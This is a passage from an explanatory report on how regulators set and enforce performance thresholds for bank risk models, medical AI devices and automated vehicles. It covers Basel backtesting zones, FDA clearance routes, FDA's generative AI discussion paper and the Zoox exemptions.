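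If trading results follow a normal distribution, a forecast with a 1% exception rate must be nearly 25% larger than one with a 3% rate. A bank with the weaker model would hold correspondingly less capital.

### What a poor backtest costs

The penalty is a higher multiplier in the bank's capital calculation. Under the 1996 framework, capital for market risk depended on value-at-risk multiplied by at least three. Five exceptions raised the multiplier to 3.4, and ten raised it to four. The current standard, the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, uses a different risk measure and a multiplier that starts at 1.5 and rises to 1.7 at five exceptions and 2.0 at ten. Under both standards, five exceptions add about 13% to capital and ten add a third. The 13% increase is meant roughly to correct the model's error. If a model's forecasts cover 98% of days, they would have to be about 13% larger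 to cover 99%.

In 1996 the Committee required a bank in the yellow zone to show that its model was sound if it wanted to avoid the increase. The Committee wanted the increase to be virtually automatic in the red zone. Supervisors can also forbid the bank to use the model.

The rules close some loopholes. The bank has to count exceptions twice, once with its actual results and once with the results it would have had without trading during the day, and the higher count applies. A day with a missing forecast or result also counts as an exception. The IDx-DR trial, by contrast, left patients with missing results out of its main analysis and tested the worst case separately.

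The weakest point is the assumption that days are independent. When markets suddenly become more volatile, a good model can produce several exceptions within weeks, all for the same reason. A contributor to a *Panel Discussion* of the 1996 rules questioned the treatment of 250 trading days as 250 separate experiments, and objected that the consequences of failure were vague and left largely to supervisors. The second objection applies more to the yellow zone than to the red. The Committee knew about the first problem and let supervisors depart from the rule after a major market shift, but only in extraordinary circumstances.

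The count also does not reflect the size of each loss. A loss of ten times the bank's forecast counts as one exception, the same as a loss one dollar over the forecast. Under the 1996 framework, supervisors should consider the size of the losses when they judge results in the yellow zone, but size does not affect which zone a bank is in.

### Newer tests for each trading desk

Good results on one of a large bank's trading desks can hide a poor model on another. According to *The Fundamental Review of the Trading Book*, a study of the reform package of the same name, critics also found that capital figures based on value-at-risk varied alarmingly from bank to bank and that banks could easily game the measure. The package bases capital on expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst days, instead of value-at-risk. It keeps the three-zone test for the whole bank and adds two tests for each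 desk seeking to use an internal model.

The first added test is another backtest. A desk fails if it has more than 12 exceptions in a year at the 99% level or more than 30 at the 97.5% level. These limits are loose. According to the Committee's table, a desk whose model had five times the proper exception rate would stay within the 12-exception limit about half the time.

The second test, profit and loss attribution, checks whether the risk model values the desk's positions the same way as the systems that calculate its official profits. For each of 250 days, the bank compares the risk model's profit or loss with the figure from its main pricing systems. The Spearman correlation measures how closely the two series rank the days from worst to best, and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. A desk is green if the correlation is above 0.80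 and the gap is below 0.09, and red if the correlation is below 0.70 or the gap is above 0.12.

This test catches a fault that counting exceptions can miss. A risk model may leave out a factor that affects prices but still forecast losses large enough to avoid exceptions in a calm year. A desk that fails either test must use the standardised approach, in which the regulator's formula sets its capital. It can return to the risk model only when it is green on attribution and has met the backtesting limits over the past 12 months. The bank must supply a year of results from both tests before the first approval, and it repeats the tests every quarter.

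These desk tests are a published standard, but the EU and the United States have been slow to make them law. In the EU, the new market-risk rules apply from 1 January 2027. The European Commission postponed them twice and has no power to delay them again. On 4 June 2026 it adopted temporary relief for both internal models and the standardised approach. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *Commission adopts Delegated Regulation amending market risk requirements* (2026), the aim was to keep EU banks from facing stricter rules than competitors in countries that were running late. MLex's *Bank-specific multiplier to offset Basel III rules put forward by EU Commission* (2026) reports that the relief would last three years and let banks offset increases in capital requirements. The European Parliament and the Council had three months to oppose it and could ask for three more.

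In the United States, the three federal bank supervisors proposed their version in March 2026, and it was still a proposal at the end of July. The existing rule, based on value-at-risk, remains in force until they replace it. Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026) says the proposal would make the standardised approach the default and allow internal models only for desks that have prior approval and pass both tests every quarter. RegAlert's *Regulatory Capital Rule* (2026) adds that the proposal would end the use of internal models for credit and operational risk, which would also end supervisory approval of those models. In the UK, internal models under the new rules are due in 2028, a year after the standardised approach, according to the consultancy iason (2026).

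A failed test could be expensive. ISDA's *US Basel III Endgame* (2026) estimates that the proposal would raise market-risk capital by about 89% if every desk used the standardised approach, and by about 30% with the mix of models that supervisors have now approved. ISDA is the trade association for derivatives markets and represents the banks that would have to hold this capital, so its estimate is not neutral. In remarks published by Mondo Visione, ISDA also asked US regulators to make the attribution test less strict, arguing that the rules could "choke off" internal models altogether.

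### Who sets the number

The Basel rule allows four exceptions in the green zone, and a bank cannot negotiate a fifth. For retinal software, US regulation requires certain kinds of evidence but sets no minimum for any performance measure. Under the special controls in the eCFR, the maker must report sensitivity, specificity, and the shares of positive and negative results that are correct, with a confidence interval for each. It must also test the software under expected conditions of use and examine how results vary with the operator and the camera. The controls do not specify a reference standard either, although the neighbouring rule for devices that detect misaligned eyes requires a "clearly defined" one.

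The maker therefore proposes the pass mark and discusses it with FDA. Abràmoff and colleagues designed the IDx-DR trial with the agency's input on endpoints, statistical tests and study design. In their 2024 paper, they say the thresholds for FDA clearance were 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, and that these came from a structured consultation of clinical experts led by the agency. Subtracting the researchers' margins of five points for sensitivity and 2.5 points for specificity gives the floors of 75% and 77.5%.

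Another company ended up with higher floors for the same type of product. AEYE Health's software, AEYE-DS, also detects more than mild diabetic retinopathy and uses the same model of camera as IDx-DR. The regulatory summary in Innolitics' *AEYE-DS* (2022) gives floors of 82% for sensitivity and 87% for specificity:

| System and images used | Sensitivity: floor | Sensitivity: result (lower limit) | Specificity: floor | Specificity: result (lower limit) |
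|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR, two per eye | 75% | 87.2% (81.8%) | 77.5% | 90.7% (88.3%) |
| AEYE-DS, one per eye | 82% | 93.0% (83.3%) | 87% | 91.4% (88.2%) |
| AEYE-DS, two per eye | 82% | 94.7% (85.6%) | 87% | 88.6% (85.2%) |
| LumineticsGo, one per eye, stricter standard | 75% | 79.6% (75.1%) | 77.5% | 88.4% (86.1%) |

IDx-DR would have narrowly missed AEYE's floor for sensitivity, since its lower limit was 81.8%. This shows that two makers of near-identical products can face different pass marks. It doesn't show that AEYE-DS is the better product, because the trials involved different patients and AEYE's included only 57 people with the disease.

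FDA cleared AEYE-DS even though it missed one of its pass marks. The system passed the trial's main test, which used one image per eye. In a secondary test with two images per eye, its lower limit for specificity was 85.2%, below the floor of 87%. The company argued that this would only send some extra patients for an eye examination and that sensitivity was even higher in this mode. The argument is medically reasonable, but the company made it after the results were known. The cleared product's instructions allow both modes.

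According to Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* (2022), the maker tested a later version of IDx-DR on data from the original trial instead of running a new one, and required it to perform equivalently to an earlier version. Reusing the data saves money and avoids recruiting more patients. But when a data set is reused, a pass mark protects against tuning the software to the test only as long as the developers cannot study the images and answers.

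A pass mark written into a rule applies equally to every bank, and outsiders can work out in advance how often it will give the wrong result. It is also hard to change, and the Basel standard still uses the green, yellow and red boundaries set in 1996. A negotiated pass mark can reflect the disease and the alternatives available to patients, but people may have to read a statistical plan to find it. Many other AI systems in these sectors have no pass mark set by or negotiated with a regulator. Developers of automated vehicles largely propose their own safety targets, banks choose the thresholds for their own credit models, and the usual cut-offs for unequal outcomes in lending are mostly rules of thumb.

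## Getting medical AI authorised for sale

Most medical AI reaches the US market without a trial like IDx-DR's. How much a maker has to prove depends mainly on which of three FDA routes its product takes, and almost every AI device takes the one that requires the least new evidence.

### The three FDA routes

The usual route is the 510(k), named after a section of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The maker chooses a predicate, a similar device already lawfully on sale, and submits a comparison of the new device with it, backed by tests. FDA reviewers decide whether the new device is "substantially equivalent" to the predicate.

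De Novo classification, the route IDx-DR took, is for devices of low or moderate risk that have no predicate. The maker must show that the device is safe and effective in its own right, and FDA decides whether general rules and special controls are enough to manage the risks. If the application succeeds, FDA creates a new category of device, and the product can serve as a predicate for later devices.

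Pre-market approval is for Class III (high-risk) devices. The maker submits scientific evidence, normally including clinical trials, and details of how it manufactures the device. There is no predicate device to compare with, so this evidence must itself show that the device is safe and effective.

Strictly speaking, FDA "clears" a 510(k) device and "approves" only a device that has gone through pre-market approval, though many people call all of them approved. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, sorted the 903 AI devices on FDA's public list at the end of August 2024 by route:

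| Route | What FDA decides | AI devices (of 903) |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | Whether the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale | 877 (97.1%) |
| De Novo | Whether general and special controls can make a new type of device reasonably safe and effective | 22 (2.4%) |
| Pre-market approval | Whether the evidence gives reasonable assurance that a high-risk device is safe and effective | 2 (0.2%) |

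The remaining two were exempt from 510(k) review. The proportions have barely changed since. Of the 1,430 devices authorised by the end of 2025, 1,376 had come through the 510(k) route, according to a count by the radiologist Pouyan Golshani and colleagues in AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*.

### How weak evidence passes from one device to the next

To judge substantial equivalence, reviewers first check that the new device has the same intended use as the old one. If the technology differs, the maker must also show that the differences raise no new kind of question about safety or effectiveness, and that the new device is at least as safe and effective as the old one. Even a neural network can therefore be equivalent to an older program with hand-written rules, if both do the same job and their test results are comparable.

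Windecker and colleagues point out that makers can often show equivalence without any clinical testing. For instance, the maker of a program that flags suspected strokes might run it on a few hundred stored scans and compare the results with those of the predicate. This saves time and money, and is reasonable if good evidence supports the predicate.

Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, argue that gaps in evidence pass down chains of predicates, the earlier devices that new ones are compared with. If the first device in a chain agreed with radiologists on old images, but nobody tested whether patients were better off, a second device that matches the first has the same gap, and so does a third that matches the second. Performance can also decline along the chain. If reviewers accepted a measured sensitivity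 up to three points below the predicate's each time (an invented allowance, to show the arithmetic), sensitivity could fall from 90% to 78% over four generations, even though each comparison showed only a small drop. FDA's rules also do not bar a device from serving as a predicate after its maker has voluntarily recalled it.

Special controls can require a new trial where comparison with an earlier product would otherwise be enough. The controls for retinal software required AEYE Health to test AEYE-DS on patients even though IDx-DR was already on sale. How much a buyer can learn from a 510(k) clearance therefore depends on the product's category, because the clearance may rest on a new trial or on comparison with a product that never had one.

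### How many AI devices there are

The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries after its September 4, 2026 update, and the latest decision on it dated from June 29, according to IntuitionLabs. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* gives the same total, up from 1,451 the year before. Golshani and colleagues counted an average of fewer than two authorisations a year between 1995 and 2014, and 331 in 2025. About three quarters of the devices are for radiology, and none went through a psychiatric review panel.

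The total is approximate. FDA finds entries by searching public documents for AI-related terms and warns that the list is not comprehensive, so a device whose summary lacks those terms may be missing. Each entry is a submission, so successive versions of one product can appear separately.

### What outsiders can learn about the testing

Researchers have used the list to check what evidence supports these devices. Windecker and colleagues examined the FDA's published information on 903 devices. Abulibdeh and colleagues searched for trials and publications linked to the 1,357 devices authorised by December 5, 2025.

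| Finding | Number | Out of | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA documents report a clinical study | 505 | 903 devices | Windecker and colleagues |
| FDA documents state that there was none | 218 | 903 devices | Windecker and colleagues |
| The study was prospective | 53 | 505 devices with a study | Windecker and colleagues |
| Results by sex are available | 145 | 505 devices with a study | Windecker and colleagues |
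| Results by age are available | 117 | 505 devices with a study | Windecker and colleagues |
| The device has a linked registered trial | 34 | 1,357 devices | Abulibdeh and colleagues |
| A linked trial measured patient outcomes | 3 | 1,357 devices | Abulibdeh and colleagues |

A prospective study recruits patients and then tests the device on them, as the IDx-DR trial did. At least 193 of the 505 studies were retrospective, meaning that researchers ran the software on existing data. Such tests are quick, but whoever assembles the data can leave out awkward cases. The documents for another 259 devices did not state the study design. Documents for only 183 devices reported sensitivity, so in most cases an outsider cannot compare the result with any pass mark.

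Of the 34 registered trials, nine had fewer than 100 participants, and only three reported results by race or ethnicity. Radiology had three trials for 1,059 devices.

The count of three devices tested on patient outcomes is low partly because Abulibdeh and colleagues included a trial only if its main measure was something like death, serious illness, hospital readmission or quality of life. Diagnostic accuracy did not qualify, so the IDx-DR trial would not count. Accuracy against a good reference standard is reasonable grounds for authorising the sale of a screening test, because the benefit also depends on whether patients then get treatment, but it doesn't show that anyone kept their sight. The search also probably missed some trials, because it relied on trial numbers in FDA's summaries and automated searches of a publication database. The earlier, shorter list included 53 devices with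 prospective studies, which also suggests that some were missed.

Defenders of the system reply more generally that public summaries leave out much of what reviewers see. Carey notes in *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update* that FDA publishes what it calls "releasable information" and omits most of what applicants submit. A reviewer may well have seen the study design and the results for older patients even if the summary omits them. Abulibdeh and colleagues accept that missing public evidence does not prove poor oversight.

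This reply explains the blanks in the record well, but it is less convincing for the 218 devices documented as having had no clinical study. Some of their makers may have tested on stored patient data without calling it a clinical study. The reply also doesn't help hospitals choose between products, because they have only the public summary and whatever the maker is willing to share.

Makers have little reason to produce better evidence once they have clearance. Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that investors in medical AI start-ups reward regulatory milestones more than proof of benefit, and that insurers cover cleared devices whether or not anyone has shown that patients do better. A company that ran a two-year trial and found no benefit would lose money and might have to drop the product.

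### Notified bodies in the European Union

In the EU, the maker of diagnostic software applies to a notified body. Under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, software that informs diagnosis or treatment is at least Class IIa, one step above the lowest class. It is Class IIb or III if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. The maker must include a clinical evaluation of the software in the files that the notified body reviews.

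For Class III devices, reviewers examine the documentation of every product. For most devices in Classes IIa and IIb, they examine only a sample from the maker's range, so a product can be certified without a reviewer having read its evidence. The FDA, by contrast, reviews each 510(k) submission.

European makers can also claim equivalence to an existing device, but the conditions are stricter. The two devices must match in their technical, biological and clinical characteristics, and the maker must have sufficient access to the data on the other device, which a competitor has little reason to provide. In the United States, a maker can name a competitor's product as its predicate without the competitor's help.

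Windecker and colleagues noted in 2025 that Europe has no dedicated public list of AI devices with the CE mark, the sign that a product meets EU rules. This makes it hard to judge how well the European system works for AI. American evidence looks thin partly because there is enough public information to count it.

European device makers have long complained that assessments are slow and expensive. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a revision that would remove the five-year limit on certificates and put some software in lower risk classes. The proposal needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council to become law. Software that moved down to Class I would generally no longer need a notified body, so it would also no longer be subject to the AI Act's high-risk duties.

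### FDA's ideas for generative AI

Both systems work best when a reviewer can test a representative sample of inputs and compare the outputs with the right answers. But a device built on a language model accepts almost anything a user types and may answer the same question differently the next day. In August 2026, FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on how it might review such products.

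Officially, FDA has yet to authorise a generative AI medical device, though that depends on how the term is defined. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) points to an UpDoc product that FDA cleared through a 510(k) in December 2025. Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares FDA applications, says the product uses a language model for conversation while a fixed protocol governs what it does.

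FDA suggests judging the risk of each function on two axes. One is the function's activity, for which Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four levels:

1. information that directs no action, such as a risk score for future heart disease;
2. information that directs an action, such as strongly worded advice to seek emergency care;
3. action under a health professional's supervision;
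4. fully autonomous action.

The other axis is the consequence of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Software that prescribes antibiotics by itself for confirmed strep throat is therefore less risky than software that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke by itself. Innolitics reports that FDA places even advice on adjusting insulin near the severe end, because following a wrong answer may seriously harm the patient.

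FDA would give little weight to labels. A chatbot that tells a patient what to do is directing action even if it adds "talk to your doctor". FDA would also consider how a conversation is likely to develop, because an exchange that begins with general information can end in instructions. It would count sending either too many or too few people to the emergency department as a fault.

FDA is considering a "competency-based" approach to testing these devices, modelled loosely on how doctors qualify. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the agency as saying that the range of possible inputs "may be too large" for the usual testing to be practical. Medical schools cannot test students on every possible patient either, so they examine them on a selection and then watch them work.

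Benchmarking, the counterpart of the examination, uses standard tests and involves no patients. Innolitics lists ten elements, and FDA would choose among them according to the device's use and risk. They include recognising an emergency, staying within the device's purpose when a user tries to push it further, indicating uncertainty, calculating doses correctly, and giving consistent answers when someone rewords the question. The maker would fix its methods and acceptance criteria in advance. Graders, including any language model used as a grader, would have to be independent of both the device maker and the developer of the underlying model.

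The second stage, clinical confirmation, corresponds to supervised practice. In rising order of rigour, the options are:

- running the device on records of real patients;
- shadow deployment, in which the device runs in a clinic but nobody treating patients sees its output;
- conversations with actors trained to play patients;
- having clinicians judge its answers in real cases;
- a prospective study, which might be a randomised trial.

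Many medical questions have no single correct answer, so the FDA also needs something to compare the device with. It suggests either the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or the performance of a median clinician. These standards are quite different, because a device could do as well as the median clinician and still disagree with the panel in many cases.

The test would cover the finished product rather than the language model inside it, which a different company often makes. FDA raises the idea of a voluntary master file, in which the model's developer would give the agency confidential information such as details of training data and known failures. Device makers could refer to the file with the developer's permission. It is unclear why a developer with many other customers would submit one.

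### What commenters disagree about

The paper is a request for comment and has no legal effect. FDA states that it is neither draft nor final guidance and sets no expectations for applications. The paper also leaves open whether the agency already has the legal powers it would need. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal policy could be months or years away, since FDA's 2019 discussion paper on AI devices led to its main guidance only years later. Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026) reports that AI is among the agency's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

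The consultation closed on October 19, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments with widely differing advice. One dispute is over what the risk grid should decide. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports using it to set the amount of evidence required, but not to determine a device's class or route, which the law already governs. The Chamber, a business federation, also wants objective criteria for placing a device on the grid. It warns that without them, two makers could describe similar products differently, and that sharp boundaries would encourage companies to design around the boundary instead of the risk. The worry is fair, because makers can already move products in and out of regulation easily by rewording their claims. Covington adds that the paper does not explain how the grid relates to Classes I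 to III, or how much evidence each part would require.

The Chamber also objects to the word "competency". It wants FDA to test software on specific tasks, because a general certificate of competence could suggest that the software has abilities nobody tested. Lenz (2026), a device regulation specialist, thinks in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the new vocabulary mostly renames verification and validation, which device makers already do. Lenz sees a more serious gap in the paper, which doesn't explain how a maker should set requirements for a product whose outputs vary. Acceptance criteria come from those requirements, so a maker that cannot write the requirements has no principled way to set a pass mark.

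The most consequential proposal is to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, whose clients would benefit from the change, argues strongly for it, saying that a pre-market study covers one version at one moment and can bankrupt a small company before it sells anything. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that she welcomed the attention to monitoring because current standards are too loose, but that does not necessarily mean she supports less testing before sale. Lenz doubts that FDA would make the trade, because the agency has been reluctant to use earlier guidance that allowed something similar for other devices.

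Commenters also disagree about who should be responsible for mistakes. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing health care providers want developers to be responsible for safety and performance, arguing that developers are best placed to evaluate their own tools. Some commenters wanted no new framework. In an earlier round of comments covered by RAPS, the device industry group AdvaMed said FDA's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology said the pathways needed updating.

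### Use before full review

Some generative products are reaching patients while this argument continues. FDA's TEMPO pilot (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes) lets selected companies collect data from real use without first obtaining pre-market authorisation. MedTech Dive reports that one participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy over the phone through an AI voice agent. The pilot tests the trade in the discussion paper on a small scale. It could produce the outcome data that most cleared devices lack, but the first patients use the product before FDA has judged whether it works.

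Utah has gone further with AI prescribing. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes a state-approved pilot that began on October 5, 2026 and lets Nolla Health's AI issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. Utah already allowed another company's AI to renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions.

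Supervision loosens in stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. On the FDA's grid, the system starts as supervised action and becomes autonomous after the 100th patient. The short list of mild treatments limits the consequences.

These samples are small for detecting rare harm. If the physician finds no serious error in the first 100 patients, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. After 500 patients with no serious error, the limit falls to about 0.6%. That limit may be tolerable for acne cream, but it would be a poor basis for giving software the same freedom to prescribe insulin. Utah can also relax only its own rules on who may prescribe, so its approval does not exempt the software from federal device law.

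## Getting an automated vehicle onto the road

A robotaxi can carry passengers in an American city even if no federal agency has examined how well it drives. In the EU and Japan, an authority must approve a vehicle before its maker can sell it.

### The American route

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and may not sell one that fails any applicable standard. According to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Sidley, federal law requires these standards to be specific and objective. Such a standard is easy to write for stopping distance or lamp brightness but much harder for giving way to a fire engine, which no federal standard covers.

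Whether a robotaxi needs federal permission depends on its hardware. Waymo, the Alphabet subsidiary that leads the American market, adapts conventional cars and keeps the steering wheel and pedals. These cars can meet federal safety standards, so Waymo needs no federal exemption to remove the driver. Zoox, an Amazon subsidiary, designed its vehicle from scratch, with two rows of seats facing each other and no steering wheel or pedals. The braking standard requires a brake pedal, so Zoox cannot certify compliance and has to ask for an exemption.

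### How Zoox got its exemption

Zoox first tried to do without an exemption. It self-certified its vehicle in 2022, according to Transport Topics' *Amazon's Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis*, and NHTSA opened an investigation into that certification the following year. In its *Request for Exemption under 49 U.S.C. § 30114* (2025), Zoox argued that the standards were ambiguous about manual controls but asked for permission to run the vehicles as a demonstration.

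NHTSA agreed in August 2025 and described the exemption as the first of its kind for American-built vehicles. The permission letter, NHTSA (2025), set 28 conditions. Zoox could not charge fares, and it had to cover or remove any statement that the vehicles met all federal standards. It could drive only on listed routes, at up to 25 mph in San Francisco and 45 mph around Las Vegas. It could run no more than 50 vehicles at a time until it had filed a month of data and met with the agency to discuss the data. Zoox had one business day to report a crash and five to report a vehicle stuck in a traffic lane for more than two minutes.

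Another condition barred the vehicles from driving in heavy smoke. In July 2026, Zoox recalled its whole fleet of 105 vehicles for a software update because they might not detect such smoke. A limit on operating conditions protects people only if the vehicle, or someone watching it remotely, can tell when the limit applies.

To charge fares, Zoox needed a different exemption, known as Part 555 after the federal regulations that govern it. An applicant must submit evidence for one of four legal grounds. NHTSA must also find that the exemption is in the public interest, and it can set any terms it considers appropriate. Zoox applied on August 22, 2025, on the ground that compliance would prevent it from selling a vehicle with an "overall safety level" at least equal to that of a compliant one. NHTSA then asked for more information about the vehicle's design, driving system and operation. The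 Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption* (2026) opened 30 days of public comment in March 2026 and drew 120 comments.

NHTSA announced its decision on July 30, 2026, eleven months after the application. Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years without meeting parts of eight standards, which cover defrosting, wipers, lamps, rear visibility, brakes, window glass and two aspects of occupant protection. Under the grant notice (NHTSA, 2026), the agency will also issue "Operational Authorizations", which it can update and expand as the driving system matures. Carrier Management (2026) reports further terms. Zoox must report crashes and inappropriate stops, keep its remote operators in the United States and publish maps of where the vehicles run. It may not sell the vehicles to the public, and NHTSA can withdraw the exemption if it sees major safety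 problems.

Jonathan Morrison, who heads the agency, told Reuters that the vehicle's systems exceed what the standards require of an ordinary car, but that the agency still wanted to make sure the driving system "will operate appropriately". The exemption leaves much of that to be determined on public roads.

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, objected that Zoox had supplied no detailed evidence of safe driving. The group's general counsel, Peter Kurdock, said in Newsday's *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026) that there was "no data behind the promises". Zoox had asked for parts of its application to be kept confidential, so the public docket contains redacted versions, and NHTSA may have seen data that the group could not. Outsiders cannot tell whether the evidence is weak or the regulator has kept it private, which is also true of FDA's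 public summaries of medical devices.

### State permits

A federal exemption lets a company deploy a vehicle that does not meet federal standards, but it does not authorize a taxi service. To run one, the company must also meet state requirements, which vary widely.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits in three stages:

1. testing with a trained safety driver in the vehicle;
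2. testing without a driver, for which the company needs a communication link to remote staff and a plan for dealing with police and firefighters;
3. deployment, which opens the vehicles to public use within the roads, speeds and weather that the permit names.

At each stage the maker supplies most of the evidence and certifies much of it itself, but officials can refuse or narrow the permit. For passenger service, California's Public Utilities Commission issues pilot permits, under which rides are free, and deployment permits, under which the company may charge. InsideEVs confirms that Zoox needs permits from both the commission and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles to offer paid rides in California.

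Arizona requires much less. A company planning to run cars without drivers sends the state transportation department a plan for dealing with the emergency services, and affirms in writing that the vehicles meet federal standards or have an exemption, can obey traffic law, and can stop themselves safely if the system fails. The state does not test the driving or make the company pass through stages. In effect, Arizona extends self-certification from equipment to driving. A robotaxi company still needs an ordinary ride-hailing permit.

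By November 2026, Zoox had been charging for rides in Las Vegas for months (Focal News, *Zoox Robotaxis Roll Into Downtown Las Vegas and Arts District*, 2026). That month it also began driving in Santa Monica, California, but with only its own employees as passengers (Hall, *Zoox Robotaxi Launches in Santa Monica*, 2026). Permits may explain only part of the difference, because a company might start cautiously in a new city whatever the law required.

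### NHTSA's plans to rewrite the standards

NHTSA is removing requirements that assume a human driver and, on a slower timetable, writing the first federal requirements for how automated vehicles drive.

In June 2026, NHTSA proposed to stop requiring a brake pedal in vehicles that no human will ever drive. The vehicles would still have to stop as well as before, so in conformity assessment terms, the agency would keep the performance standard and remove the design standard attached to it. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* lists other proposals on gear shifting, windscreen wiping and tyre labels, as well as plans to revise the rules on lighting, mirrors, dashboard controls and stability control. Tesla, which has begun producing the Cybercab, a robotaxi without human controls, would be among the beneficiaries.

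The agency expects that individual exemptions "may no longer be necessary" when this work is finished, which would save manufacturers a great deal of time. But NHTSA examined Zoox's driving system before allowing paid service only as part of the exemption procedure, which is also the only source of Zoox's special reporting duties. Without replacement rules, a vehicle with no pedals could reach the road on the manufacturer's assurance alone, as a converted car already can.

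The replacement is supposed to be a set of "behavioral competencies", with tests to measure them. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that Morrison wants standards objective enough for a manufacturer to "know with certainty" whether its vehicle meets them. Morrison hopes to finish before the current presidential term ends in January 2029. The schedule looks tight, because in July 2026 the agency had not yet asked for public comment, and the $5 million research consortium meant to supply the data has a three-year programme. Developers can also train for the exact test scenario if NHTSA publishes it, but varying the scenario would give manufacturers less certainty than Morrison has promised.

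In the meantime, NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance for the first time since 2017. The comment period on the topics alone runs until July 31, 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a service that tracks vehicle rules. A bill in Congress, the SELF DRIVE Act, which Representative Bob Latta introduced in February 2026, would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and aims to replace state-by-state rules with a federal framework. If state permits ended before the federal driving standards were in place, California would lose its reviews with nothing equivalent to replace them.

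### Type approval and the UN rules

Under type approval, the manufacturer applies to a national authority and submits its design documents and test results. The authority, usually working with an outside laboratory, audits the manufacturer's procedures, checks the evidence, and witnesses or repeats some of the tests. If satisfied, it issues a certificate covering every vehicle built to that design, and later checks that the factory is still following the design.

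Until 2026, countries had no common rules for approving a vehicle that drives itself in general traffic. On 24 June the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body in which governments agree on vehicle rules, adopted them after about ten years of work. They do not apply to driver assistance. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) sets out the main duties of the maker:

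- run a safety management system, meaning company procedures that cover the driving system from development to retirement, and have it audited;
- show that test environments, including simulations, are credible;
- demonstrate through simulation, track tests and road trials that the system poses no unreasonable risk;
- equip the vehicle to record safety-relevant data;
- monitor vehicles in use and report on how they perform.

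An automated driving system (ADS) must drive at least as well as a competent human, but the rules set no numerical threshold for this. Sidley, describing the January draft, quotes requirements such as "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision" and notes the lack of quantitative limits. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said the rules rely more on safety management, a safety case and monitoring than on strict "pass/fail criteria". The manufacturer therefore proposes much of the standard for passing and the authority judges it, much as medical device makers propose standards and the FDA judges them.

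Siddartha Khastgir, a professor of vehicle safety quoted in University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), expects the rules to prevent the fragmented approaches that have caused developers extra work. Makers will not have to prepare a different kind of file for each country. But differences could return, because two authorities may disagree about which risks are unreasonable. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement from the international motoring federation, calls the rules a beginning and warns against treating them as "definitive validation" of the technology.

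### When the UN rules apply, and to whom

Delegates adopted the same requirements twice, under two treaties with different members. The 1958 agreement has 62 parties, including EU countries, Britain and Japan. They recognise one another's approvals, so a manufacturer with a certificate from one country can sell in the others without further checks. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports that the United States, Canada and China do not belong to the 1958 agreement and voted under a 1998 agreement that has no mutual recognition.

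According to the formal treaty notice, United Nations (2026), the 1958 version of the rules, UN Regulation No. 185, counts as adopted at the end of January 2027, six months after 30 July 2026, unless more than a fifth of the parties object. UN News had expected the rules to take effect in about a month. With 62 parties, blocking adoption would take 13 objections, which is unlikely because the parties that voted were unanimous. A single country can stay out by giving notice that it disagrees or does not intend to apply the regulation. Recognition covers only the sale of the vehicle, and national traffic law still determines where it may drive with nobody at the wheel.

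Members of the 1998 agreement decide through their own lawmaking whether to adopt the text and how much of it. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy it into federal regulations, although it may influence what American regulators regard as good evidence. A duty to pose no "unreasonable risk" would be hard to reconcile with the American requirement for objective standards. At the same June session, the forum amended roughly 90 older regulations to fit vehicles without driver controls. NHTSA is making similar changes one standard at a time.

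### The EU, Britain and China

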